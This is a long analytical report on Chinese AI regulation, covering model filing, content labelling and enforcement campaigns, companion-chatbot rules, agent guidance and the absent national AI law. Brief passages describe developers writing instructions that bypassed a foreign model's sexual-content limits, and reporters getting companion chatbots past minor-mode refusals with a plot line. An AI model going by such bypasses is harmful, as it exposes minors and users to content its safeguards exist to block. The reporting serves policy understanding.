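However, Beijing's share of the national total barely moved, from about 27% in February, when the city had 216 filed models, to about 26% at the end of October. If the two-month average gave Beijing companies a large advantage, one might expect that share to have risen. The concentration of filings in Beijing probably reflects where AI companies are based more than how their local office treats them.

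Some local governments pay companies to file. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm that completes filing. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*, an analysis of registry data, also describes local governments using fiscal competition to shape clusters of AI companies.

These subsidies only partly fit the implementation-gap theory. As the theory predicts, local governments are competing over a result that their superiors can easily count. But the theory also suggests that localities will shirk central rules that burden local companies, and here they are paying companies to comply. Because the subsidies reward each approved filing rather than safety, they could instead encourage companies to file algorithms they hardly use.

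There is much less evidence on how strictly provincial offices review models. Some of Bit Wise's sources claimed that the offices tested models themselves, while others claimed that they only forwarded documents to Beijing. Bit Wise suggests that both could be true in different provinces but calls this speculation. Nobody has published rejection rates by province, or sent the same model to two provincial offices to compare the results.

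A lenient province can give its companies only limited help, because the central CAC makes the final decision on every large-model filing. A provincial office can delay a model or help its developer prepare, but it can't approve one on its own. It may also have a reason to be strict, since a central rejection sends the company back to the beginning and could embarrass the office that forwarded the file. Within the filing system, this central control is the strongest evidence against the implementation-gap explanation.

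Local differences are more likely to show up in registration, because the local office decides. Beijing announced 106 new registrations on 19 November 2026, while Shanghai's batches between July and November ranged from 4 to 13, judging by headlines listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But the two cities may publish at different intervals, and Beijing has more AI companies, so the gap may not reflect different standards.

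Local practice may also differ from the national description. In the Guangzhou guide, filing and registration follow the same route, and the province passes both to the central CAC, while the CAC's notices assign registration to local offices. The guide may be out of date or loosely written, but a company reading it would reasonably expect a longer process than the CAC describes.

### Penalties for services that skip filing

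According to Pi and colleagues, a company that does not file may face a blocked launch, a forced takedown, fines or, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. The recorded cases are milder. *企业AI备案了吗？* (Zhu and Lü, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, describes a company that built a question-and-answer feature on another company's filed model and assumed that the model's filing covered its own product. During a local inspection, officials disagreed and told it to complete the procedure and correct the problem.

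Many companies seem to have made the same assumption. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide drive against misuse of AI and made unfiled and unregistered services a priority of its first phase. Officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in that phase, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That total covers many kinds of violation, so readers can't tell from it how many products lacked a filing. In June the CAC also opened a platform where the public can report violations involving AI, according to Legal 500.

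Registrations then rose from 49 in March and April to 224 in September and October. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because more companies are adding AI to their products. But registrations had been flat in the first four months of the year, and after the drive began they grew much faster than filings. The most likely explanation is that many apps had been operating without registration and the drive pushed their owners to comply.

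That would be a gap between the rule and its enforcement that lasted more than two years after the 2023 measures took effect. Zhu and Lü mostly describe businesses that misunderstood their duties, and small offices may not have known which apps were using which model, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that local officials were protecting companies. The central CAC also stepped in once it made the problem a priority, which suggests that it had not been content to leave the rule unenforced.

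App stores give the central government a way to enforce filing that doesn't depend on the provinces. Pi and colleagues report that some stores have removed apps that didn't comply and now ask for an algorithm filing number before listing new ones. A store serves the whole country, so an app from a lenient province faces the same check as any other. But websites don't need a store, and an algorithm filing number proves only that a company has completed the easier of the two tracks.

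The best-known removal, of chatbot apps from a leading store in the summer of 2023, also concerned a permit other than the CAC filing. In a message to developers, quoted by Xie and Zhao (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, the store cited the deepfake rule and the lack of required licences, including one from MIIT. This is good evidence that stores act on official pressure, but weaker evidence that they were checking CAC filings at the time.

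### What officials can check

Officials can check some parts of a filing easily. They can count the blocked keywords and test questions, and they can use the test accounts to ask the model about subjects the Party considers sensitive. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the testing would focus on content, though the CAC has not published what its testers ask.

Training data is much harder to verify. A company reports that its reviewers sampled thousands of items and found few problems. An official would need access to the data and a lot of time to confirm this. Pi and colleagues doubt whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Their suspicion is reasonable but untested, because they could not observe how officials review a file.

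The workload lends this some support. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough review for high-risk models. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and reduce its cost to companies. Only 190 models had completed the process by then. In the first ten months of 2026 the central CAC approved 497 more, or two to three per working day, not counting any it sent back.

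Updates are another weak point. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and AI developers revise their models constantly. Yet the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to only one filed service. Perhaps most updates don't count as changes, or the CAC handles them without an announcement. If neither is true, many of the models now in use differ from the ones officials tested.

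### Open-weight models and internal use

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Zhu and Lü explain that a company that does this with an unfiled model and offers the result to the Chinese public under its own name will usually need full large-model filing. It can't use registration because its service doesn't rely on a filed model. The 2025 standard dropped the rule on base models, so the company can build on an unfiled foreign model if its own service passes.

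It is not always clear which procedure applies to a company that adapts a filed model. Writing instructions for the model, connecting it to the company's documents or changing the format of its answers normally leaves the company on the registration track, but substantial retraining may not. Zhu and Lü find no published threshold for how much retraining is too much, and recommend looking at whether the model's weights have changed, whether it can do new things, and who controls it and is responsible for its output. A provincial office therefore has real discretion over which procedure a company must follow, and this is probably where local differences would matter most to a small developer.

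The filing duty applies to services offered to the public, wherever the model runs. The CAC's list for September and October includes three services that run on the user's phone, and Apple has completed filing for its Apple Intelligence service on tablets and laptops. But someone who downloads an open-weight model for private use does not go through the filing procedure. The downloaded weights also don't include the keyword lists and filters that officials approved for a public chatbot.

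The 2023 measures exempt internal use, so a company can give its staff a chatbot without filing or registering it, although the laws on personal data and trade secrets still apply. It is less clear whether products sold only to other businesses need filing. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public" broadly and may ask for large-model filing for some of these products.

Some institutions keep track of their internal models. Peking University's registration form for campus AI projects, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), records whether the base model is foreign, whether it has a filing number, and whether the users are only the developers, one department, the whole university or the public. The filing system does not give the CAC a similar inventory of the models that companies use only internally.

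## Labels on AI-generated content and the campaigns that enforce them

A company files its chatbot once, before launch, but must label its output for as long as the service runs. The 2022 deepfake rule already required labels on content that might mislead people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out who must add the labels and where. The CAC issued the measures in March 2025 with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator (NRTA), and they took effect on 1 September with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025.

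The measures rank low even among China's AI rules. In its questions and answers on them, the CAC calls them a "normative document", a kind of official notice that ranks below a departmental rule. The measures set no fines. Article 13 leaves punishment to the four agencies, which must rely on other laws and rules.

### Visible and hidden labels

A visible label is one that users can clearly see or hear. It must mention AI and state that the content is generated or synthesised, although a small "AI" mark is enough for text. Chatbots, image and video generators, cloned voices and face swaps need visible labels where people might otherwise be misled. The technical details below come from the text of GB 45438-2025.

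| Content | Form of the visible label | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words or a small "AI" mark at the start, end or middle | Clearly legible |
| Image | Words along an edge or in a corner | Characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice or a rhythm at the start, end or middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words along an edge or in a corner of the opening picture | Same height as for images, shown for at least two seconds |
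| Virtual scene | Words along an edge or in a corner of the opening picture | Same height as for images |

The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". A chatbot can instead display a permanent notice on the conversation screen.

The hidden label is a short record in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture, recording or video. It shows whether the content is AI-generated, which company produced it and the number the company gave it. A platform that later distributes the file adds its own name and its own number for the content. Investigators can trace a fake video to the service that made it if the record survives.

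The metadata record is often lost, because a screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without it. A digital watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, is harder to lose, but the measures only encourage companies to use one. The CAC explains that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden labels in text are still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. The standard also reserves space in the metadata for a digital signature that would reveal tampering, but companies can choose whether to use it.

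These choices fit the idea that standards supply the working rules. The measures state general duties, and the standard specifies the character heights, display times and metadata fields. But this standard is binding in its own right, whereas the chatbot standard depends on the filing procedure for its force. The CAC's Party office proposed it and is responsible for it, and its foreword lists no companies as drafters. But the CAC said it consulted widely and ran technical trials, and the concessions on cost suggest it listened to industry.

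### From generation to upload

Suppose someone asks an AI video service for a clip of a flooded street, and the clip is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. The service must state in a corner of the opening frame that AI generated the clip, in characters at least 54 pixels high, and keep the words there for at least two seconds. It must also put its name, a number for the clip and the value "1", meaning AI-generated, in the metadata. If the user downloads the clip, the file must contain both labels.

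The user then posts the clip on a video platform. The measures require users to declare AI-generated content and mark it with the platform's labelling tool. The platform must provide this tool, remind users to use it, and check the file's metadata. When it finds the "1", it puts a notice beside the video stating that the content is AI-generated, and adds its own details to the file.

If the user first records the clip from a screen, the metadata is lost. If the user then declares that the clip is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be and records the value "2". If the user declares nothing but the platform's software detects the words in the corner or other traces of AI, the platform labels the clip as suspected AI content and records the value "3".

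But if the user also cuts off the first two seconds and the software finds no other traces, viewers see a flood with no notice. The user has broken Article 10, which bans maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding labels and supplying tools to do so, but the platform may have done everything the measures require.

Article 9 also allows a service to provide a clip without a visible label, which an advertising studio might need, if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must record who received the clip and keep that record for at least six months. The user must still declare and label the clip before publishing it.

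Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether the app generates AI content and, if so, check the developer's labelling materials. Developers must also submit these materials for algorithm filing or a security assessment. Officials and stores can therefore find a missing label before launch, but neither check shows whether the service keeps labelling its output afterwards.

### Penalties for missing labels

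The first penalties came within three months. In November 2025 the authorities summoned the operators of a group of apps and gave them deadlines to correct their labelling, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). They also removed apps from stores or shut them down.

In February 2026 the CAC turned its attention to the people posting content. It penalised 13,421 accounts and had more than 543,000 items removed, according to TechNode (2026). *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that the accounts were on platforms including Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat.

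Many of these posts were deceptive as well as unlabelled. The violations included invented incidents and impersonation of public figures, which officials could have punished under older rules. The action is therefore weak evidence that officials act against harmless content, such as an AI-generated landscape, just because it lacks a label.

On 28 April the CAC announced penalties for three ByteDance services: the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, or Catbox, where users create virtual characters; and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, or Dreamina. The CAC found that they had not labelled AI content effectively and had broken the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 measures on generative AI and the labelling measures. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) lists the sanctions as summonses for the operators, orders to correct the problem,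 warnings and strict penalties for the staff responsible.

The announcement mentioned no fine on ByteDance or suspension of the services, and Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. For a company of ByteDance's size, the harm probably came from the public criticism and whatever happened to the managers. The labels had been compulsory for almost eight months, and ByteDance had the engineers and money to add them.

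The central CAC directed local offices to summon the three services, as MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026) reports. Local officials may have been reluctant to confront a leading company, or the CAC may simply have wanted the case to have national authority. The published accounts don't show which office found the problem first.

### How a campaign runs

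Two days after the ByteDance announcement, the CAC launched a four-month national campaign against misuse of AI. It is part of the CAC's "clear and bright" series, which targets problems ranging from celebrity gossip to online fraud. These campaigns are the standard example of campaign-style enforcement, in which officials concentrate on a named problem for a few months instead of relying on steady inspection.

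A campaign begins with a central notice that lists the problems and divides the work into phases. The first phase in 2026 dealt with AI services, including unfiled models, unsafe training data and weak labelling, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). The second dealt with the content people make with those services. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the targets included "digital swill", meaning AI-made material with muddled logic, harmful values or distorted versions of cultural stories.

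Provincial CAC offices supervise the platforms based in their area. They tell platforms to inspect themselves, and also run their own searches and follow up on complaints. Jiangsu province opened its own channel for public complaints alongside the CAC's national one, and explicitly accepted reports of missing labels. The CAC's published reports on the campaign mention no numerical quotas for provinces, so it is unclear whether officials had to reach a set number of removals.

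Finally, the CAC publishes totals and examples. The examples include partly obscured account names and describe what each account did, so other users can see what officials are looking for. They also identify the platform where each account was active, which puts pressure on the platforms.

The CAC runs these campaigns so often that calling them "short drives" is slightly misleading. China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) describes a three-month campaign against AI misuse that began on 30 April 2025. Its first phase included labelling, months before the new measures took effect. In February 2026 the CAC announced a month-long drive for the Spring Festival holiday that also covered AI misuse, according to Jiang's *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (2026). Together with the four-month campaign, these drives were due to fill about half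 of the 16 months from May 2025 to August 2026.

### The 2026 figures

The CAC reported on the two phases separately, in a statement on phase one in July and a statement on phase two in September.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak content filters, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, fake online engagement |
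| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts dealt with | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and similar products dealt with | Over 14,000, including AI agents | Over 2,400 |

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material where AI models will learn from it. In phase one, officials also took down more than 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets.

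The figures that reached foreign readers cover only phase two. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) presents 5.61 million removals as part of the nationwide campaign without mentioning the earlier phase. But the CAC had already reported more than 6 million removals in July, so the September figure of 5.61 million can't be the total for both phases. The full campaign removed at least 11.6 million items and dealt with about 75,000 accounts.

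Labelling was a named target only in phase one. None of the seven groups of examples in the September statement is about a missing label. The examples include accounts that rewrote classic novels with AI, faked disaster footage, put public figures' faces on dancers or made disturbing cartoons for children. The figure of 5.61 million is therefore very weak evidence of whether people label AI content.

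The CAC's phase-one total also combines missing labels with other violations, so it doesn't show how many labels were missing. A machine-written summary in OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), dated early May, reports that over 98,000 accounts were removed for unlabelled content, more than the entire four-month campaign dealt with for all violations. The two counts probably cover different periods or include different kinds of action.

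### Beijing, Shanghai and other provinces

According to the September statement, provinces used different methods. Beijing's office told platforms to improve their review systems to recognise new variants of banned content. Shanghai's office pressed platforms to inspect themselves and correct what they found, and issued a public information pack on the risks of AI apps. Zhejiang gave its main platforms individual compliance advice, while Guangdong held meetings with important sites and followed up problems app by app.

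The Beijing and Shanghai offices seem to have used the same basic tools, though the CAC highlighted different ones for each. Beijing also used platform self-inspection in phase one, along with regular patrols, technical screening and tips. In phase two, Shanghai also told platforms to act against more accounts and illegal content.

These accounts come from the CAC, which had an incentive to show that each province was working hard. It published no provincial totals and no comparison of how different offices handled similar violations. The differences between provinces are poor evidence that any of them protected its own firms, because they could reflect local companies as much as local attitudes. A province with large video platforms needs different methods from one with many small app developers.

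### What the counts leave out

The number of removals does not clearly measure compliance, because it can rise when officials search harder, when more people break the rules or when there is more AI content overall. According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), people in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. The 11.6 million removals in the 2026 campaign equal less than 1% of that total, but the comparison is rough because removals also included text and pictures, and many clips were never posted.

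A fake earthquake video that millions of people watched also counts the same in the totals as a vulgar picture that nobody opened. The totals do not show how long an item stayed online, whether a banned user returned with a new account, or how often a platform wrongly removed or labelled something a person had made.

The most useful figure would be the share of AI-generated posts that carry a correct label, but no independent audit seems to have measured this on Chinese platforms. Outside China, the publication Indicator has reported that platforms fail to label AI content despite promises from companies such as Meta and LinkedIn, so a Chinese audit might well find gaps too.

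Researchers could audit labelling fairly easily. They could generate a few hundred clips with Chinese AI services, check each file for both labels, upload the clips to the main platforms and record which notices appeared, then repeat the test with the metadata removed. Outsiders can't inspect a company's training data this way, so labelling should be one of the easiest duties in Chinese AI law to verify from abroad.

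### Whether campaigns have lasting effects

O'Brien and Li found that local officials prefer duties their superiors can measure. This is an argument for campaigns, which can turn a neglected rule into such a duty for a few months. A campaign gives a provincial office a deadline, a reason to confront a powerful local company and results to report. It can also bring agencies together, as in Guangdong, where the CAC office set up joint supervision with other departments.

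The same incentives can also make campaigns less effective. Once a campaign ends, superiors start counting something else, and companies that expect this can wait for it to end. This fits O'Brien's view that crackdowns limit evasion without ending it. Officials under pressure to produce totals may also prefer deleting thousands of easy items to making one large company redesign its software.

Some of the labelling record supports the first view. Huawei added a special check of filings and labels to its app store during phase one, although the law had required stores to check labelling materials since the previous September. The campaign seems to have pushed Huawei to start or tighten its checks when the law alone had not. The CAC also reports that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot strengthened their labelling during phase two, but it gives no measurements.

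Xiaohongshu, the social network also called RedNote, acted before the four-month campaign began. In February it announced that it would label AI posts that its software detected and restrict the reach of AI posts that users had not declared, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). The CAC had just announced its action against 13,421 accounts, so fear of penalties may have contributed to the decision. Restricting reach also gives users a reason to declare AI content even when officials aren't checking.

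The evidence for fading effects is less direct. The CAC ran campaigns on labelling in spring 2025 and spring 2026, and ByteDance's failures came to light between the two, which suggests that the first campaign did not solve the problem. But the duties became more detailed in September 2025 and the amount of AI content grew enormously, so the second campaign doesn't prove that companies had improved and then relapsed.

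New registrations of AI apps kept rising after the campaign was due to end, but registration is only partly comparable to labelling. A company registers an app once, so a campaign that persuades it to register may have a lasting result even if routine inspection remains weak. But the company has to label every new file, which gives it many more chances to stop complying.

Campaigns are most likely to have a lasting effect on labelling where companies have built the checks into their software. An automatic label costs little to keep once engineers have added it to a video generator, and a platform can read metadata on every upload. Extra staff who search for disguised AI videos are a continuing expense, and a platform has less reason to keep paying them when officials turn their attention elsewhere.

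## The rules for companion chatbots and AI agents

The labelling rules are meant to protect people who might mistake AI content for something real. The CAC's next rule dealt with people who know they are talking to a machine and become dependent on it anyway.

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft measures on "anthropomorphic interactive services" and gave the public until 25 January to comment. The draft applied to AI services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication style and engage in "emotional interaction" with the public in China. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) point out that this definition could cover nearly every chatbot, since most will discuss feelings if a user wants to.

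The draft required companies to assess users' emotions and their level of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme distress or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, the service had to suggest a break. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide or self-harm, a human employee had to take over the conversation and the company had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use "emotional companionship services", a term the draft left undefined. Companies also needed each user's separate consent before training a model on their conversations.

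The CAC was regulating an industry that the government wants to expand. In August 2025 the State Council had called for faster development of companion apps, as Dong and Wang note in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026).

### What changed by April 2026

The final text came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The CAC issued it with the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR, the market regulator. The process took 104 days, two weeks longer than for the 2023 measures on generative AI.

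The table compares the Chinese draft, as the news site Huanqiu published it, with the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text (2026).

| Subject | December draft | April final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: "emotional interaction" | Art. 2: "sustained" emotional interaction; exempts customer service, work, education and research tools that don't involve it |
| Training on conversations | Art. 15: separate consent for all user conversations | Art. 16: separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
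| User speaks of suicide | Art. 11: human takes over; company contacts guardian or emergency contact | Art. 13: company offers help and contacts them; no human takeover |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Art. 12: guardian's consent | Art. 14: banned |
| Other companion services for minors | Art. 12: guardian's consent | Art. 14: guardian's consent only under age 14 |
| Guardian's right to have a minor's chats deleted | Art. 14: yes | Not mentioned |
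| Imitating an elderly user's relatives | Art. 13: banned | No ban |
| Emergency contact or guardian details | Art. 11: minors and the elderly | Art. 12: all users |
| Easy exit from a conversation | Art. 18: emotional companionship services | Art. 19: all services under the rule |
| Fines where no other law applies | Art. 29: none | Art. 30: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health is harmed |

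The final text softened the requirement to get users' consent before training on their conversations more than any other rule, and that requirement would have hurt the industry most. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on users' conversations by default and let users opt out, as the national standard allows. If companies had to ask each user first, they would get almost no such data. Under the final text, a company would probably need consent to train on a user's account of an illness, but not on a chat about a film. It would still have to sort millions of conversations to find the ones that need consent.

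The human takeover would have required companies to keep staff on call at all hours. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, cited by Singer and Sheehan, warned that it could also make a crisis worse, because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation the user thought was private.

The final rules for minors are stricter than the draft in one respect and looser in others. The draft would have let a 16-year-old have an AI boyfriend if a parent agreed. The final text forbids this even if a parent agrees, but lets the same teenager use other companion services without parental consent. It also drops the parent's right to have a teenager's chats deleted. Geopolitechs had criticised that right because a virtual companion might be a lonely 16-year-old's only outlet.

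The rules on political content became stricter on paper, as they had in 2023. The draft banned content that endangers national security or harms the national honour. The final text added separate bans on inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

The 2023 measures mostly softened between draft and final text, but in this rule the CAC relaxed several expensive duties while adding fines and an outright ban.

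### Who changed the text

Singer and Sheehan predicted in February, six weeks before the final text, that the CAC would probably soften or remove the clause on training data, and they doubted that it would apply such strict duties to every chatbot. Both predictions were correct, which is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. But they reasoned that CAC officials themselves would not want to damage China's competitiveness in AI. If so, the CAC could have made both changes without pressure from a ministry or a company.

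Some additions suit the agencies that joined. The final text supports domestic algorithms and chips, as the 2023 measures did after MIIT and the NDRC signed them. The draft referred only to "relevant departments", but the final text names the ministries that share supervision and requires provincial CAC offices to share companies' safety assessments with them. This fits the narrower version of the bargaining theory, in which ministries divide up enforcement.

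Other changes don't fit this explanation well. When the Ministry of Public Security joined the algorithm and deepfake rules, both gained anti-fraud duties. This time the draft already required companies to have a system against telecoms fraud, but the final text dropped it from the list of required systems. The final text still tells companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user faces a serious financial loss, so the police may not have minded.

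Fines rose or appeared in the two rules that SAMR signed, in 2021 and 2026, and disappeared from the 2022 and 2023 rules, which it did not sign. Four cases are too few to prove that SAMR insists on fines, and the 2026 text doesn't list it among the agencies that impose them. The CAC may instead invite SAMR to sign rules on subjects it already plans to treat as consumer protection.

Companies had an obvious interest in the clause on training data, but there is no public record of who asked for what. Before MIIT signed, Li Qiangzhi of CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, wrote an official explanation that was published with the draft and defended its aims. This makes it less likely that MIIT initially opposed the text.

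### The missing definition

The final text narrows the scope to "sustained" emotional interaction without defining how long or intense the interaction must be. Dong and Wang list this definition among the rule's weaknesses. They also criticise the rule for identifying vulnerable users only by age, and propose considering users' mental state too.

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, had called for submissions on an accompanying standard by February. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who belongs to the committee, proposed a test with three criteria, which Singer and Sheehan describe:

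- the system is actively recognising the user's emotions
- the results affect its answers
- it responds in a "structured empathetic style"

Under Hong's test, a conversation that met any two of the criteria would count as emotional interaction. A language-tutoring chatbot that detected a student's frustration and switched to easier exercises would meet the first two, even if it never said anything affectionate. The final text exempts teaching tools without sustained emotional interaction, so the test would now also need to measure duration.

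Companies had to comply before they had this detail. On the day the rule took effect, Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, which runs TC260's secretariat, still listed supporting standards as a next step, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), from the *Economic Information Daily*. The labelling measures, by contrast, took effect on the same day as their standard.

### AlienChat and other local cases

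Courts were dealing with companion apps before the CAC published its draft. The best-known case concerns AlienChat, whose developers connected it to a foreign language model in 2023 and wrote instructions that bypassed the model's restrictions on sexual content. They promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the users who created them. The app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid a total of 3.63 million yuan, according to the *Yangtse Evening Post*'s report on the appeal (2026).

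Police in Shanghai's Xuhui district had the chats of 150 randomly selected paying users examined. The examiners classed 3,618 of the 12,495 chats (29%) as obscene, but those chats involved 141 of the 150 users. In September 2025 a court convicted two developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. On 3 December 2026 Shanghai's No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to producing and disseminating such material but kept the sentences unchanged.

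A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, reached a similar conclusion about a service that generated obscene pictures as well as chats. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the developers had built, so the developers controlled the output and had "produced" it. *Legal Daily*'s *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利,开发者获刑* (2026) reports that all six defendants received sentences of from three years and one month to three years and ten months, although they had collected only about 170,000 yuan. The second AlienChat developer received a sentence at most half as long for an app that earned about 20 times as much. The defendants' roles and the material differed, so the comparison only hints that local courts treat such cases differently.

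Local cases like these can help central drafters by showing how a product works and makes money, through evidence that police can seize but a regulator might never see. They also test who is responsible and expose the limits of existing law. Prosecutors could charge the AlienChat developers over obscene chats, for example, but not for making users dependent on the app.

It is unclear whether the AlienChat case influenced this rule. The first verdict came three months before the draft, and Jia and Long (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, mention media reports that extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent. But Li's official explanation cites US lawsuits accusing the companion app Character.AI of encouraging teenagers' suicides, and Italian penalties against another companion app, Replika. The 2023 measures also already contained the idea that providers are responsible for what their models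 produce, so the courts may have been following the CAC.

The new rule gives provincial CAC offices more regular information about companion services. Companies must send their provincial office a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The office reviews these assessments every year and can inspect a company on site.

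Shanghai's CAC office also acted against companion apps through a "clear and bright" campaign on AI. *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard) reports the office's own figures, including more than 14,000 user-made companion chatbots removed and over 18,000 accounts penalised. The figures don't separate sexual content from harm to minors or other violations, so it is hard to tell from them which problems the office considered most serious.

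### What companies did when the rule took effect

Three of the largest companies withdrew their user-made characters instead of adapting them. Tencent's Yuanbao removed the feature on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen scheduled its removal for 15 July, the day the rule took effect. These characters were a sideline for general chatbots and may not have been worth the effort of checking every user's age and mental state.

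Specialised companion apps stayed open, with weaker protections than the rule requires. On the eve of the deadline, *Southern Metropolis Daily* reporters tested ten of them for *AI拟人化新规前夜,实测十款应用未成年人模式,仍默许亲密交互* (2026). All ten had a minor mode, but only two could verify a user's age, and none fully blocked intimate role-play. Several characters refused to become a child's boyfriend or girlfriend when asked directly, but accepted the relationship after the reporters typed a line of plot saying that time had passed and the two had fallen in love.

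These apps were not yet breaking the rule, because it took effect the next day. A month later, *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), in *Beijing News*, described a girl in her last year of middle school who had four accounts on one companion app, three of them registered as adult accounts. On those three, the app mostly offered her romantic plots. One case doesn't show how common this is, but other teenagers could easily copy her method.

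In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI rather than real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Officials can easily check that an app has a minor mode. To find out whether it works, they would have to hold long conversations with it, as the reporters did, and the theory of implementation gaps predicts they will do this less reliably.

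### Guidance for AI agents

Xinhua reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had suspended their "AI agent features", which could give the impression that China was restricting agents. Maynard traces the confusion to the word *zhinengti*, which Chinese companies use both for chatbot characters and for agents in the usual sense, meaning systems that break a goal into steps and use other software to carry them out. The companion rule covers the characters, while the government chose guidance for agents that carry out tasks.

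The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT issued this guidance, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents, in May 2026. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), dated 8 May, an official named three risks: leaks of private data, actions beyond an agent's authority, and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. The official promised clear "red lines" but presented the document mainly as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

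The adoption target is probably the main reason agents received guidance. Ministries and provinces will have to report progress towards 70%, and new binding duties could slow adoption. But support for the industry can't be the whole explanation, because the State Council also wants more companion apps.

The CAC also had fewer cases of harm to learn from with agents than with companion apps, which had worried parents and led to lawsuits and convictions. For companion apps, it could adapt tools that China already used against video game addiction, such as time reminders and minor modes, but it had no ready-made remedy for agents. Agents also work in every part of the economy, so a single rule on them would affect many more ministries and companies than a rule on emotional chat.

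The signatories fit this difference. The three agencies that signed the agent guidelines had also signed the companion rule four weeks earlier, so the companion rule's binding status can't be explained by its sponsors caring less about industry. The police and SAMR, which signed only the companion rule, are mainly enforcers. They may have pushed for binding duties, but the CAC more likely brought them in because it had already decided to write some.

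Agents are still subject to binding law, including the laws on personal data and cybersecurity and, if they write text for the public, the 2023 measures. But those measures focus on what a model produces, and an agent can do damage without producing forbidden text, for example by deleting files or sending money to the wrong account.

The guidance may also be temporary. The 2021 guidance on delivery riders came only a month before a draft rule that protected them.

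## The national AI law that has not been passed

A general AI law would outrank all of China's existing rules on algorithms, chatbots and labels. It could also do what no ministry can do alone, such as create a single AI regulator. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, but three and a half years later the legislature has still not reviewed a draft.

### The legislative plans from 2023 to 2026

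Each year the State Council publishes a plan of the bills its ministries are drafting for the legislature. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which does most of the legislature's work, publishes its own annual and five-year plans.

Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that the State Council's plan for that year included preparing a draft AI law. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, expected a draft within the year. The State Council listed the law again in 2024, but its *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) names 16 bills to submit that year and 25 more in preparation, none of them an AI law. Its only sentence on AI, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, is about advancing legislative work for AI's "healthy development".

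The State Council used more ambitious wording in 2026. It promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But it again left an AI law off its lists of 14 bills to submit and 28 in preparation.

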